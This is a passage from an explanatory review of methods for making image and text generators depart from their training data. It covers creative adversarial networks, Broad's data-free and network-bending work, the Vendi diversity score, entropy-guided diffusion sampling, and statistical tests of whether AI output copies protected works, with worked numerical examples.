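penalty = −Σ [ (1/K) ln pₖ + (1 − 1/K) ln(1 − pₖ) ], over every style k

K is the number of styles and pₖ is the probability the discriminator gives to style k. With two styles, the formula reduces to −ln p − ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first style. The penalty is 1.39 when p is 50%, 2.41 when it is 90% and 4.62 when it is 99%, and it has no upper limit. The generator therefore receives a large penalty for an obviously cubist picture, even if the picture is convincing.

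This is a narrow idea of novelty. The style probabilities add up to 100%, so a picture that blends all 25 styles and a picture that resembles none of them can get the same score. The penalty also depends only on style. It would penalize a cubist painting of a subject nobody had painted before, but not a dull abstract painting that the discriminator can't classify.

Elgammal and colleagues showed the results to online workers, along with pictures from an ordinary GAN, 25 paintings by Abstract Expressionists and 25 works from the 2016 Art Basel fair. The table gives the share of responses that attributed each group of pictures to a human artist. The question about who made each picture came first in the first experiment and last in the second, after questions about qualities such as novelty and complexity.

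| | Asked first | Asked last |
|---|---|---|
| Creative adversarial network | 53% | 75% |
| Ordinary GAN | 35% | 65% |
| Abstract Expressionists | 85% | 85% |
| Art Basel 2016 | 41% | 48% |

People took the CAN pictures for human work more often than they did the Art Basel works. They also liked the CAN pictures more, rating them 3.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for the Art Basel works. To the researchers' surprise, the 21 people in a third experiment rated the CAN pictures above both sets of human art for apparent intention, structure, communication and inspiration.

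The comparison between the CAN pictures and the Art Basel works favoured the machine, because the researchers had left out Art Basel works with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, two of the best clues that a person made something. Only 18 people took part in the first experiment. More importantly, passing for human work is not evidence of deviation. Elgammal and colleagues acknowledge that a system that copied human art perfectly would pass more often. They also leave open whether people preferred the CAN pictures because they like older styles.

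Their fourth experiment came closer to testing deviation. Art history students compared CAN pictures with pictures from a version that had learned the style labels but had no ambiguity penalty. They chose the CAN picture as more novel 59% of the time and as more appealing 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The effect is modest and its cause is uncertain. The version without the penalty produced hazy portraits and landscapes, while the CAN pictures were mostly abstract, so the students may have been responding to abstraction rather than to a new style.

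Jerry Saltz, the senior art critic at New York Magazine, was harsher. He reviewed several works of AI art on television in February 2018 for VICE News' *How does A.I. art stack up against human art*. He declined to compare a picture by the Rutgers University team's system to any artist's work because "I don't think any artist was this boring", as Cascone reports in *Please Enjoy This Video of Jerry Saltz Reviewing Art*. Broad's doctoral thesis, *Expanding the Generative Space* (2024), quotes Saltz as also complaining of "a lack of originality in the idea that generated it", though it wrongly places him at the New York Times.

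Saltz's complaint points to a real weakness, although he was one critic judging one picture and knew that a machine had made it. A classifier with 25 labels may be unable to choose one for a picture that looks entirely familiar to someone who has seen thousands of abstract paintings. Smithsonian Magazine's *With AI Art, Process Is More Important Than Product* replies to such critics that the creative process matters as well as the final image. That is a reasonable defence of artists who experiment with generators, but it applies less to this system, because Elgammal and colleagues designed it to work without a human artist.

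The writer Ian Bogost objected instead to the theory that new styles come from small changes to old ones. According to Boing Boing, he called it "a convenient take" for people whose method has to start from a training set. The theory does suit the method, but that doesn't make it false. Later researchers have kept using the penalty. Khan (2024), for example, added it to two versions of StyleGAN, a more capable type of GAN.

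### Two generators and no data

A GAN gets its variety from its training data, because the generator has to match many different pictures. Terence Broad, an artist and researcher, wanted to avoid relying on other people's work, so in 2019 he and Mick Grierson replaced the training data with a second generator. The discriminator learned to tell the two generators' pictures apart, while each generator learned to make pictures that the discriminator would attribute to the other.

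The method failed in this form. Broad reports that each generator soon produced nearly the same picture every time. The goal does not discourage this, because two generators that always output the same grey square imitate each other perfectly.

He then added a term that rewards each generator for varying its colours more than the other does. Suppose each generator makes two pictures, and we compare the amount of red in one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The first generator's values are 0.2 and 0.8, which have a variance of 0.09. The second's are 0.4 and 0.6, with a variance of 0.01. The first's variance is higher by 0.08, so the term pushes the second to spread its values further. Once the second's variance is higher, the term pushes the first instead. The program makes this comparison across the whole batch of pictures, separately for red, green and blue.

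With the new colour term, the generators produced simple, varied fields of colour after only 1,500 training steps on one graphics card. Broad turned the original experiments into a series of video works called *(un)stable equilibrium*. He also tried replacing the discriminator with two standard measures of distance between pictures. This made little visible difference, so he suspects that the colour term determined most of the look. The guidance that normally comes from data therefore came largely from Broad, who wrote the colour term and used his own taste to guide several weeks of trial and error.

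The pictures look like Mark Rothko's paintings. Broad named the folder for his first successful run "Rothko-esque", and a woman at a conference refused to believe that he hadn't trained the networks on abstract art. This resemblance is a problem for his starting assumption that anything a network produces without data must be novel. A network that has never processed a painting can't copy one, but it can still produce something similar, like the second poet in *Feist*. Training without data makes the network independent of earlier works, but it doesn't guarantee that the output is novel. Broad himself was not independent of those works, because he knew Rothko's paintings when he decided which experiments to keep.

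### Training a generator towards "fake"

Broad's next method starts from a trained GAN, a version of StyleGAN that produces realistic faces. He froze the discriminator's weights, then reversed the generator's goal by training it to make the discriminator more confident that the generated pictures were fake.

The faces started out realistic, became disturbing and then dissolved into abstraction. Broad describes this as crossing in reverse the uncanny valley, the dip in people's comfort with figures that look almost human. For *Being Foiled* (2020), he stopped partway and used pictures from one hand-picked moment.

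If he let the training continue, the generator collapsed. The goal has no natural stopping point, so training kept making the pictures look more fake, and in some runs the loss fell below −600,000. Within 1,000 steps, the generator was producing much the same image from different starting noise. This collapsed generator is extremely far from its training distribution but has almost no variety, so a large divergence doesn't mean that a generator has become more inventive.

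The result also depends on the particular discriminator. During normal training, the discriminator keeps learning to detect new flaws in the generator's pictures, so a frozen copy detects only the flaws it was detecting when the developer saved it. A copy saved at another moment would change the faces differently. Broad concedes that nobody could reproduce his pictures without the same saved networks and the same random numbers.

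When Broad repeated the experiments for his thesis, he replaced the loss with its natural logarithm. The slope of ln x is 1/x, so when the loss is 1,000, a given change in it has a thousandth of its previous effect on training. This slowed the runaway process enough for him to train for 10,000 steps, and one run was still producing new abstract shapes after 100,000.

The logarithm also leaves the goal undefined for part of the training, because the loss tends to become negative and negative numbers have no real logarithm. Broad was surprised that the program didn't crash. It probably kept running because it needs only the logarithm's slope, 1/x, to update the weights, and 1/x is defined for negative numbers too, where it is negative. The updates would then push the loss back up each time it fell below zero, which would explain why the process never settles.

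That restlessness became the subject of the second series of *(un)stable equilibrium*. In *Still searching for an (un)stable equilibrium*, Broad (2026) sets out the rules for the series. Every network must start with random weights, and he may not use outside data, a network trained on outside data, or any outside formula for beauty. The logarithmic loss satisfies these rules if both the generator and the frozen discriminator start with random weights. But then the discriminator has never learned what a real picture looks like, so which images it scores as "fake" depends only on its random weights.

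The first series showed what the networks could produce after training, while the two works in the second show the training itself. For *(un)stable equilibrium 2:1*, Broad generated a picture from the same starting noise at every training step and joined the pictures into a video. The other work, *2:2*, follows three starting points at once. Broad hopes that watching the training will help people understand how such networks learn.

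### Network bending

Broad was dissatisfied with both approaches because they reduced variety and were hard to control. Grierson told him he wanted to "stick my hand in the model and squeeze it". Network bending comes close to that by changing the numbers that pass between a network's layers while the network produces a picture, without changing its weights.

A simple network with two layers turns an input x into a picture p like this:

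p = σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)

W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the layers, and b₁ and b₂ are fixed amounts that the layers add. The function σ is a simple operation applied to each number, which here replaces negative numbers with zero. To bend the network, the artist inserts a function f between the layers:

u = σ(W₂ f(σ(W₁x + b₁)) + b₂)

Suppose the input is 1 and the picture has only two pixels. The first layer has two units, which calculate 3 × 1 − 1 = 2 and 1 × 1 + 0 = 1. The second layer then makes the pixels from those two values:

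- first pixel = first unit + 2 × second unit + 1
- second pixel = 4 × first unit − second unit

Without bending, the pixels are 5 and 7. The table shows what two different choices of f do.

| f | Units after f | Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2, 1 | 5, 7 |
| Switch off the first unit | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Double the second unit | 2, 2 | 7, 6 |

In the second row, the last pixel would be −1, but σ turns it into 0. The bent network also produces an output that the original network could not produce from any input. In the original network, a first pixel of 7 always comes with a second pixel of 11.4, so no value of x gives 7 and 6. This is what Broad means by expanding the range of a generator, and it makes bending different from searching harder among the pictures a model can already make.

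In an image generator, each layer holds many small maps of the picture, and f can be almost any image-editing operation. Broad's version can multiply or invert a map's values, shift or rotate the map, or thicken or thin its shapes. Changes in early layers can deform a whole face, while changes in later layers affect textures and colours.

Some layers have 512 of these maps, and altering just one usually has very little effect. Broad therefore trained a small network for each layer to group maps that look alike, using 1,000 pictures the model had generated. This produced three to five groups per layer. In a face generator, switching off one group in the sixth layer removed the eyes, and thickening the shapes in another enlarged the nose. An artist who wanted to make the ship's masts lean in the earlier harbour example would need a group that affected the masts.

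Sometimes only one operation reveals what a group does. In a generator of church pictures, switching off one group changed very little, but multiplying its values removed the trees and revealed the building behind them. The same setting can have very different effects on different groups. An artist can control f exactly and repeat it on the same starting noise, but f does not measure how far the finished pictures have moved from the training distribution.

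### Which methods still depend on other people's works?

Most of these methods start from a model already trained on existing images. Broad and colleagues note that few train a model from scratch, partly because GANs are difficult to train reliably. The generator that Broad trained to produce images classed as "fake" had first learned from photographs of faces on Flickr, and he bent models trained on the same faces and on photographs of churches. Creative adversarial networks have no base model, but their discriminator learns from tens of thousands of paintings by other artists.

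Bending or fine-tuning a model does not undo any copying its developer did to train it. Broad had to consider this when he extended network bending to sound. He had no suitable model, so he trained one on 3,461 tracks from music he had bought, relying on a British copyright exception for non-commercial research. He did not publish the tracks or the model.

Some methods of training "without data" still use it. In one such method, two networks develop a set of visual symbols to communicate, but the information they exchange comes from existing datasets. Broad's rules for *(un)stable equilibrium* exclude this.

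In *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data*, Abrahamsen and Yao (2023) trained their networks on photographs they had taken themselves. One network turns a photograph into a limited number of brush strokes, and another has to reconstruct the photograph from the painting. The strokes must convey the subject economically, and a style emerges from that constraint. Abrahamsen and Yao can also vary the style by borrowing the look of a second photograph, and their examples include a dandelion, a pigeon and a tower.

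They call this "objective proof" that the model does not plagiarise human styles. It is good evidence of where the styles came from, but, as with the Rothko resemblance, it can't rule out that a style looks like an existing one. With this method, the model also loses the guidance it would get from painters' choices.

### How much has anyone measured?

There is little quantitative evidence of how well these methods work. The standard scores for generators reward similarity to the training data, so they are little help. In 2021, Broad and colleagues called for measures of how a generator had departed from its training data, including whether its outputs had become more or less varied and whether the change affected fine details or overall structure. Three years later, Broad still judged his own results mainly by eye and listed measurement as future work. Elgammal and colleagues collected people's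 ratings, but ratings of novelty do not measure distance from the training paintings.

In *Creative divergent synthesis with generative models*, Chemla--Romeu-Santos and Esling (2022) made the same complaint about evaluation. They proposed a new training goal called Bounded Adversarial Divergence, which, as its name suggests, is meant to encourage departure within limits, and described their results as preliminary. The code, published by domkirke as *divergent-synthesis*, applies the idea to small pictures of handwritten digits to extrapolate "new numbers", and includes several numerical measures of the results. Digits are convenient for testing because a classifier can check whether an output matches a known digit, but success with them would be weak evidence that the method works for paintings or songs. In a companion paper, *Challenges in creative generative models for music*, Chemla--Romeu-Santos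 (2022) argues that most music generators can't leave the domain of their training data, and that the usual evaluations don't detect this.

Ye et al. (2022) tested a method on two kinds of image, using two of Boden's criteria for creativity. They counted images as valuable if the images fell into the desired categories, and as novel if the images varied a great deal. The novelty test is weak because images can differ from each other without being new, so a model that perfectly imitated a varied collection would pass it.

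All of these methods were either developed before large diffusion models became dominant in image generation or first tried on smaller networks. Broad's thesis describes later attempts to bend diffusion models. *Imaginative Generative AI* (Farnia, Goli and Gohari, 2026) steers the large diffusion models Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt-Σ towards a chosen level of variety without retraining them.

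## Can the amount of departure be set and measured?

An artist who bends a network can choose exactly how to alter it, but not how far the pictures will move from the training distribution. To control that, researchers need to measure both how varied the generator's output is and how far it is from the training data. A divergence measures only the distance, so it would not have revealed that Broad's face generator had collapsed.

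### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure that ecologists use for species. A wood with ten equally common species of tree has a diversity of ten. If nearly every tree is an oak, the diversity is only slightly above one, even if the other nine species are still there. Pictures don't come sorted into species, so Friedman and Dieng start from how similar the pictures are:

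1. Choose a similarity function that gives 1 for identical pictures and 0 for pictures with nothing in common.
2. Compare every pair among the n pictures, enter the results in an n-by-n table (a matrix), and divide every entry by n.
3. Calculate the matrix's eigenvalues, μ₁ to μₙ. These numbers describe how the set spreads across independent directions. They are never negative and they add up to 1.
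4. Combine them into the score: exp(−Σ μᵢ ln μᵢ).

The score is an effective number of different pictures. For two pictures with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so the score is 2 if the pictures have nothing in common, 1.75 if their similarity is 0.5, and 1 if they are identical.

In the toy collection from earlier, suppose pictures of the same kind count as identical and pictures of different kinds have nothing in common. The nonzero eigenvalues are then each kind's share of the collection.

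| | Portraits | Landscapes | Still lifes | Abstracts | Fifth kind | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 3.60 |
| Narrow generator | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.56 |
| Equal shares | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Narrow, with a fifth kind | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.74 |

The Vendi score measures variety rather than novelty. The generator with equal shares scores higher than the data although it makes no new kind of picture, while the generator in the last row makes a new kind and still scores well below the data.

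The Vendi score measures variety better than the average difference between items, which was the usual measure for generated molecules. One molecule generator that Friedman and Dieng tested was among the most diverse by average difference but had the lowest Vendi score, because it produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can get a high Vendi Score, so researchers should also measure quality. Copying can score well too, because a program that returned training pictures at random would produce output about as diverse as its training data. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) applied several versions of the score to 40 image generators. The models that scored highest on one version produced many near-duplicates of their training pictures.

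### Are generators less varied than their data?

Friedman and Dieng (2022) found that none of the image generators they tested matched the diversity of its training data. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) makes the same comparison for more generators.

| Pictures | Real pictures | Most diverse generator | Least diverse generator |
|---|---|---|---|
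| ImageNet, a broad collection | 2,534 | 2,280 | 1,655 |
| Faces | 513 | 344 | 153 |
| Bedrooms | 275 | 239 | 197 |

When the comparison was repeated with four networks for describing pictures, the real pictures always scored at least as high as the generated ones. None of the generators in the table is newer than 2023, and none is a current commercial system. Variety is also harder to measure when a generator follows written prompts, because some of the variety comes from the prompts. *Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) adapts the measure for that case.

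Farnia and colleagues think part of the shortfall arises before training, because a finite collection tends to look less diverse than the distribution it came from. Suppose four kinds of picture are equally common, so the true score is 4. If we draw two pictures, they are the same kind a quarter of the time and score 1. Otherwise they score 2, so the average is 1.75. They proved that the expected logarithm of the score never falls as the sample grows. For real pictures, the score was still rising at 20,000 pictures, about the most for which they could compute it exactly. Scores can therefore be compared fairly only between samples of the same size.

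They also trained the image generator StyleGAN-XL on different amounts of ImageNet. It scored 2,203 when trained on the full dataset, 1,432 on half and 255 on a tenth.

The size of the collection can't be the whole explanation. A tenth of the collection was about 100,000 pictures. If the model had returned those at random, a batch of 20,000 would have contained about 1,900 repeats and scored nearly as high as real pictures. The small collection was therefore far more varied than what the model learned from it. The loss had little effect on another measure, coverage, which is roughly the share of real pictures that have a generated picture close by. Coverage fell only from 0.96 to 0.93.

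### Choosing a level of variety

In *Imaginative Generative AI*, published in August 2026, Farnia and colleagues use the same measure to set a target for a generator:

minimise D(Q; P_ref) subject to H(Q) ≥ ρ

Q is the new distribution, and P_ref is the reference distribution, usually the base model's. H is spectral diversity, the natural logarithm of the Vendi score, and ρ is the chosen minimum for H. The method looks for the distribution closest to the reference among those that meet this minimum.

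The "Entropy Wall" is the diversity of the data itself, H(P_data). In the toy case it is ln 3.60, or 1.28. A target below the wall restores variety that the base model has lost. A target above it rules out the training distribution, so even a model that imitated its data perfectly would have to change. Crossing the wall causes no sudden change, and a generator can do so while staying very close to its data.

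When D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the base model, the best solution multiplies each picture's probability by an exponential factor:

Q(x) = P_base(x) × exp(λ G(x)) / Z

G(x) is large when Q rarely produces the picture's features. λ sets the strength, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add to 1. Because G depends on Q, the unknown Q appears on both sides of the equation.

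In the toy case, G is minus the logarithm of a kind's share. If we ignore the method's small smoothing term, each new share is proportional to the old one raised to the power 1/(1 + λ). The table applies this to the earlier generator that boosted the most common kinds by cubing every share.

| | Base model (λ = 0) | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 64% | 40% | 33% |
| Landscapes | 27% | 30% | 28% |
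| Still lifes | 8% | 20% | 23% |
| Abstracts | 1% | 10% | 16% |
| Vendi score | 2.43 | 3.60 | 3.88 |
| Divergence from the data (bits) | 0.37 | 0 | 0.04 |

With λ at 2, the generator recovers its training distribution exactly. At 5, it departs from that distribution by giving the same four kinds more even shares. A test with eight known components had a similar result. Reweighting first brought the components close to their true shares, then made the shares more even than in the data.

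Recovery is perfect in the table only because cubing distorts the shares in a regular way that the formula can undo. When λ is 1, the narrow generator with 70% portraits scores 3.58, almost the same as the data. But it then makes 47% portraits and about 18% of each other kind, because nothing in the base model shows that landscapes should be more common than abstracts. The researchers proved that, below the wall, the ideal solution is never further from the data than the base model is, but they don't claim that every change recovers something real.

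Reweighting also can't create anything the base model never produces, or completely remove anything it can produce, including a memorised work. The earlier generator that dropped abstracts has three kinds left, so its score can't exceed 3, and no value of λ would raise it to the wall at 3.60. Real image generators are less restricted because they usually give some tiny probability to pictures nobody has seen them make. Raising that probability enough could produce pictures that look entirely new.

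### Steering a diffusion model

The researchers apply this without retraining by changing how a diffusion model removes noise. At each step, the program estimates what the finished picture will look like, calculates which small changes would give it rarer features, and adjusts the step in that direction. It uses a single estimate of the finished picture, whereas the exact calculation would average over every finished picture that the noisy one could become. There is no general limit on the error this causes.

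The program also needs data on which features are rare. The researchers generated 2,048 pictures with the unaltered base model, measured their features and kept those measurements fixed. Each later picture is therefore independent of the others, unlike in methods that push the pictures in a batch apart.

The formula calls for the features of the new distribution, but the method uses those of the base model. In the toy case, this substitution makes the method overshoot. Setting λ to 1 already gives equal shares, and setting it to 2 makes 85% of the pictures abstracts. Diversity did not reverse like this in the image experiments, but the toy case shows why λ doesn't directly set a level of variety. The researchers chose λ and then measured the resulting variety.

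The method was tested on 100 ImageNet categories with DiT-XL-2, a diffusion model. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) was used to measure how far the generated pictures were from real ones. It compares the average and spread of features computed by a network called Inception. Recall is roughly the share of real pictures that fall within the range of the generated ones.

| | FID | Distance with DINOv2 features | Recall | Spectral diversity |
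|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.00 | 118.3 | 0.598 | 2.04 |
| λ = 1.2 | 5.92 | 123.0 | 0.696 | 2.35 |
| λ = 2 | 6.37 | 143.5 | 0.727 | 2.50 |
| λ = 3 | 8.13 | 170.7 | 0.760 | 2.63 |

Diversity, measured by Vendi score, rises throughout, from the equivalent of 7.7 distinct pictures to 13.9. FID falls at first, which suggests that the method restores some of the variety the base model had lost, then rises as the pictures move away from the data.

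Farnia and colleagues caution that a rising distance doesn't directly measure a fall in picture quality. FID would rise if the generator made excellent pictures of a new kind or if its pictures became blurred. But the result doesn't show that quality held up, and nobody rated the pictures. The trade-off also begins at different points under the two distances. With λ at 1.2, the pictures are closer to the data than the base model's when measured by FID, but slightly further away when measured with features from DINOv2, another network.

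CADS, an older method that adds noise to the instructions a model receives, had an FID of 6.05 at a diversity of 2.57. Reweighting had a higher FID (6.37) at a lower diversity (2.50), though its recall was higher. The newer method's main advantage is that it defines a target and a reference point, which CADS does not.

Random noise also raises diversity, so the researchers compared it with their method on simple artificial data, at the same level of diversity. Noise blurred every cluster of points in all directions, while their method mostly filled the gaps between clusters and left the clusters recognisable.

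The results from Stable Diffusion XL are only examples, but they show more clearly what the extra variety looks like. When prompted for a gouache painting of an underwater scene, the base model mostly generated images of coral reefs and schools of fish. The steered model added divers, vehicles and buildings. These are unusual responses to the prompt, though divers and vehicles are not new subjects for a picture.

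### Rewarding original text

For text, one approach is to reward a language model for being original while checking that it still does what the user asked. In the thesis *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Creativity* (Franceschelli, 2025), Giorgio Franceschelli proposes scoring an answer T to a request S like this:

score = a log p(S given T) − b log p(T given S)

The first term is meant to capture value. If a reader could guess the request from the answer, the answer is probably a good example of what the user wanted. The second term is meant to capture originality, and is larger when the model was unlikely to give that answer. The weights a and b set the balance between the two terms. Both probabilities are averages per token, so long answers aren't penalised for their length.

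Here are three invented answers to a request for a happy haiku about rain, with both weights set to 1.

| Answer | p(request given answer) | p(answer given request) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar poem | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.22 |
| An unusual poem | 0.3 | 0.01 | 3.40 |
| Near-nonsense | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 3.91 |

The unusual poem scores much higher than the familiar one, but the near-nonsense scores higher than both. Franceschelli recognised that the two parts of the score, value and originality, vary by very different amounts, so he tried standardising them separately. In another version, he ranked answers on each part and then combined the rankings.

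He tested the idea by training Llama 3 8B to write poems, then checked them for overlap with about 84,000 public-domain poems. For the styles used in training, the longest match averaged 8.0 tokens per poem before training and 9.9 after training with the basic score. The longest match in any poem fell from 57 tokens to 49. Each group had only 25 poems, so these results are not evidence that the basic score made the poems more original.

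The score also counts whatever is unlikely under the model as original, because Franceschelli regards the model as a compressed version of its training data. But an existing poem that the model produced without having memorised it could still score as highly original.

### Does a new sequence of words make writing creative?

Another way to measure originality in text is to look for n-grams (sequences of n words) that don't appear in a large collection of existing text. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether n-gram novelty matches what professional writers consider creative.

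The study used 50 passages of New Yorker fiction and had two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, write passages based on summaries of them. It used these models because their training data is public, which made it possible to measure how unusual each phrase was. Twenty-six writers then judged individual phrases. To count as creative, a phrase had to make sense on its own, fit its context and seem original. The writers made 8,618 judgments, including those in a small follow-up with newer models.

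N-gram novelty is evidence that a phrase is creative, but it doesn't reliably show whether any particular phrase is. An increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty nearly doubled the odds that a writer would judge a phrase creative. Still, about 91% of judgments on the most novel quarter of phrases did not rate the phrase as creative. A high percentage is to be expected, because the writers rated only 7% of phrases as original.

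N-gram novelty also gives low scores to some creative phrases made of ordinary words. About a quarter of the phrases that at least one writer considered creative scored below average. One writer praised "Even when you're here, you're not here" for conveying emotional distance, although its score was among the lowest in the study.

For OLMo-2, an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered the odds that a phrase fitted its context by about 38%. The researchers found no such effect in the human passages. In the follow-up, writers objected to GPT-5's phrase "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The odds of producing a creative phrase were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for human writers, but each model wrote only five passages, and newer models have since replaced both.

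Saakyan and colleagues also asked language models to rate the novelty of writing. On a separate set of texts, these ratings matched experts' preferences better than an n-gram measure did. But the models had particular trouble spotting phrases that didn't fit their context, a fault that n-gram novelty also misses.

### Every score depends on the chosen features

Measuring variety requires deciding which differences count. Friedman and Dieng compared two ways of describing pictures of cats. Features from the Inception network separated the cats by breed, while raw pixels mainly separated the pictures by brightness and colour. A generator could therefore count as more diverse in raw pixels just by varying the lighting, without showing any new breed.

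Even with the same features, the score depends on the scale of the similarity function. A common function is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two pictures' features and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If σ is 0.5, two pictures at a distance of 1 score 1.98, so they count as almost two different pictures. If σ is 2, they score only 1.25, little more than one picture.

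The same model can get very different Vendi scores in different experiments. Farnia's two 2026 papers both report a score for DiT-XL-2 using DINOv2 features, but one score is 604 and the other is 7.7. The papers use different similarity scales and differ in other experimental details, so neither score reflects the model alone.

The position of the Entropy Wall also changes with these choices. A set of pictures could be more varied than the data under one set of features and less varied under another. Farnia and colleagues acknowledge this and define imagination only relative to a chosen set of features. They also checked their results with Inception, which had not guided the pictures. This helps guard against a generator that scores well on one network without changing much else, but Inception also learned from existing pictures. A new way of painting might differ from earlier ones in a respect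 that neither network detects, and it would then add nothing to the score.

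## Does departing from the data prevent copying of particular works?

A divergence or diversity score measures a generator's output as a whole, but a copyright claim concerns a particular work. If the generator rarely copies that work, the copies have almost no effect on the score. A generator's output distribution can therefore differ greatly from its training distribution while the generator still reproduces a training picture. The generator can also stop reproducing that picture with its output distribution barely changing.

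Suppose 1% of a base model's outputs are near-copies of a photograph it has memorised. An artist who wants more variety reweights the outputs to favour rare features. Because the photograph is unusual, the weight of its near-copies doubles from 1 to 2, while all other outputs keep a combined weight of 99. Near-copies now make up 2/101 of the output, or 1.98%. The table compares this change with two others to the same model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each departs from the base model.

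| | Near-copies | Divergence from the base model (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 0 |
| Weight of near-copies doubled | 1.98% | 0.005 |
| Near-copies removed | 0% | 0.014 |
| Near-copies raised to half of all outputs | 50% | 2.33 |

The model that never copies the photograph is further from the base model than the one that copies it twice as often as the base model does, and the model that copies it most often is the furthest away. The photographer therefore could not tell from the divergence alone whether a model copies the photograph more or less often than the base model.

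The entropy-guided reweighting from the previous section can't remove the near-copies, because the ideal distribution that Farnia and colleagues define still includes everything the base model could produce. In practice the sampler only approximates this distribution, but it uses general features to guide generation and doesn't check for memorised works.

The reweighting could make copying either more or less common. It will probably reduce copies of a memorised stock image that resembles thousands of others, because it favours rare features. Unusual pictures are a greater concern, since the extractions from Imagen showed that models memorise some of those too.

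### A statistical test of whether AI art is distinct

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that courts should compare whole bodies of work, because nobody can check every picture a generator might produce against every earlier one. Their test works like this:

1. Take a sample of pictures from each source and use CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, to turn each picture into a list of numbers.
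2. Calculate the average similarity within each sample and between the two samples. Add the two averages within the samples and subtract twice the average between them.
3. Shuffle the pictures between the two samples 500 times and repeat the calculation. If the real result is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the sources differ.

If the average similarity is 0.6 among the human pictures, 0.7 among the AI pictures and 0.4 between the two groups, the score is 0.6 + 0.7 − (2 × 0.4), or 0.5. Two samples from the same source should score about zero.

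They applied the test to 7,500 pictures in ten styles, a third of them by human artists and the rest by two early image generators, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion. The AI pictures differed from the human ones in every style, and six to ten pictures from each source were usually enough to detect the difference. The average score for Stable Diffusion was 0.837, close to the 0.859 between Art Nouveau and Japanese ukiyo-e prints. People had told the same AI pictures from human art only about 58% of the time.

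Newer models differed more. In a separate comparison across all ten styles, the score rose from 0.078 for Latent Diffusion (2021) to 0.169 for FLUX-Krea (2025). The researchers also compared 200 of Monet's water lily paintings with AI imitations, and the score rose from 0.181 to 0.501 between the same two models.

Mukherjee and Chang reason that if a model merely regurgitated its training data, its pictures would be statistically indistinguishable from human art. Since the pictures are distinguishable, they conclude that the models mostly blend what they have learned into something new. The evidence that the pictures differ from human art is strong, but the conclusion about regurgitation doesn't follow from it.

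A program that stored 50 Baroque portraits and displayed one at random would output only copies. It would still count as distinct under the test, because Baroque art also includes altarpieces, battles and still lifes. A source can pass just by being less varied than human art, and image generators are usually less varied than their data.

A model that copies occasionally would pass too. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge this and describe such a model as a mixture in which a share ε of the outputs comes from the training data and the rest is new. If the copies are typical of the human art and the similarity function stays the same, copying multiplies the score by (1 − ε)². Copying 1% of the time would lower a score of 0.837 to 0.820. Even a model that copied half the time would score 0.209, far above the score of 0.027 between Impressionism and Realism.

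Failing the test would not be evidence of copying either. The perfect imitator in the toy case would be indistinguishable from its training data even if it painted a new landscape every time. The rising scores of newer models are also ambiguous. Mukherjee and Chang note that these models often produce something closer to a photograph or a 3D render than a painting, so the higher scores may only mean that the models are worse at imitating paint.

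The researchers therefore recommend a separate search for copies. In their own search, they compared 2,500 pictures from each model with 2,500 human artworks and flagged any that were suspiciously close. Their threshold would flag about 25 pictures per model by chance, but it flagged none from Stable Diffusion and seven from Latent Diffusion. All seven had different subjects from the paintings they matched.

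The search provides weak evidence about memorisation, because the 2,500 artworks stood in for training data that the researchers didn't have. Stable Diffusion learned from more than two billion images, so the search covered less than one in 800,000 of them. The dataset's makers had based their prompts on human artworks, which made a match more likely, but a model could still copy many other pictures undetected.

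### Comparing a model with one that never had the work

Vyas and colleagues proposed a guarantee about individual works, called near access-freeness. For each protected work, they imagine a "safe" model whose developer trained it without that work. The actual model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, no output is more than 2ᵏ times as likely as it would be from the safe model. Adding up the probabilities of all the near-copies of a work gives this bound:

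chance of a near-copy ≤ 2ᵏ × chance of a near-copy from the safe model

Suppose the safe model would produce a near-copy of a certain poem once in a billion attempts, by coincidence. If k is 10, the actual model can produce one at most about once in a million attempts. If k is 30, the bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no protection. A suitable k therefore depends on how unlikely a coincidence would be, which differs between a short poem and a novel.

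The definition protects individual works, not an artist's whole catalogue, because copyright doesn't protect style. A model can therefore meet the definition while imitating an illustrator's style very closely. Liang and Lu also imagine a generator trained without the protected work, but they would treat dependence on the work as infringement in itself.

Training a separate safe model for every work would take far too much computation. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two, so that each work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. They then give every output the lower of its two probabilities and rescale these to add up to 100%. In the example below, each half contains one photograph that its model has memorised, and the two models give every other output the same probability.

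| | First model | Second model | Lower probability | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Photograph B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| New pictures | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Each of the two models copies half the time, but the combined model never does. It is twice as likely as either one to produce a new picture, so k is 1.

In another example, the two models differ in only 1% of their outputs, but that 1% consists of verbatim copies. The combined model stays within about 1% of both and almost never copies. Most users wouldn't notice such a small change, but it would matter a great deal to the owners of the copied works.

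They tested a related method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures, after adding many copies of two images. They generated pictures with a model trained on all the data and rejected a picture if this model was more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely to generate it as at least one of the models trained on half the data. The method rejected 3.5% of the pictures, and none of the 2,000 accepted pictures they sampled was a copy.

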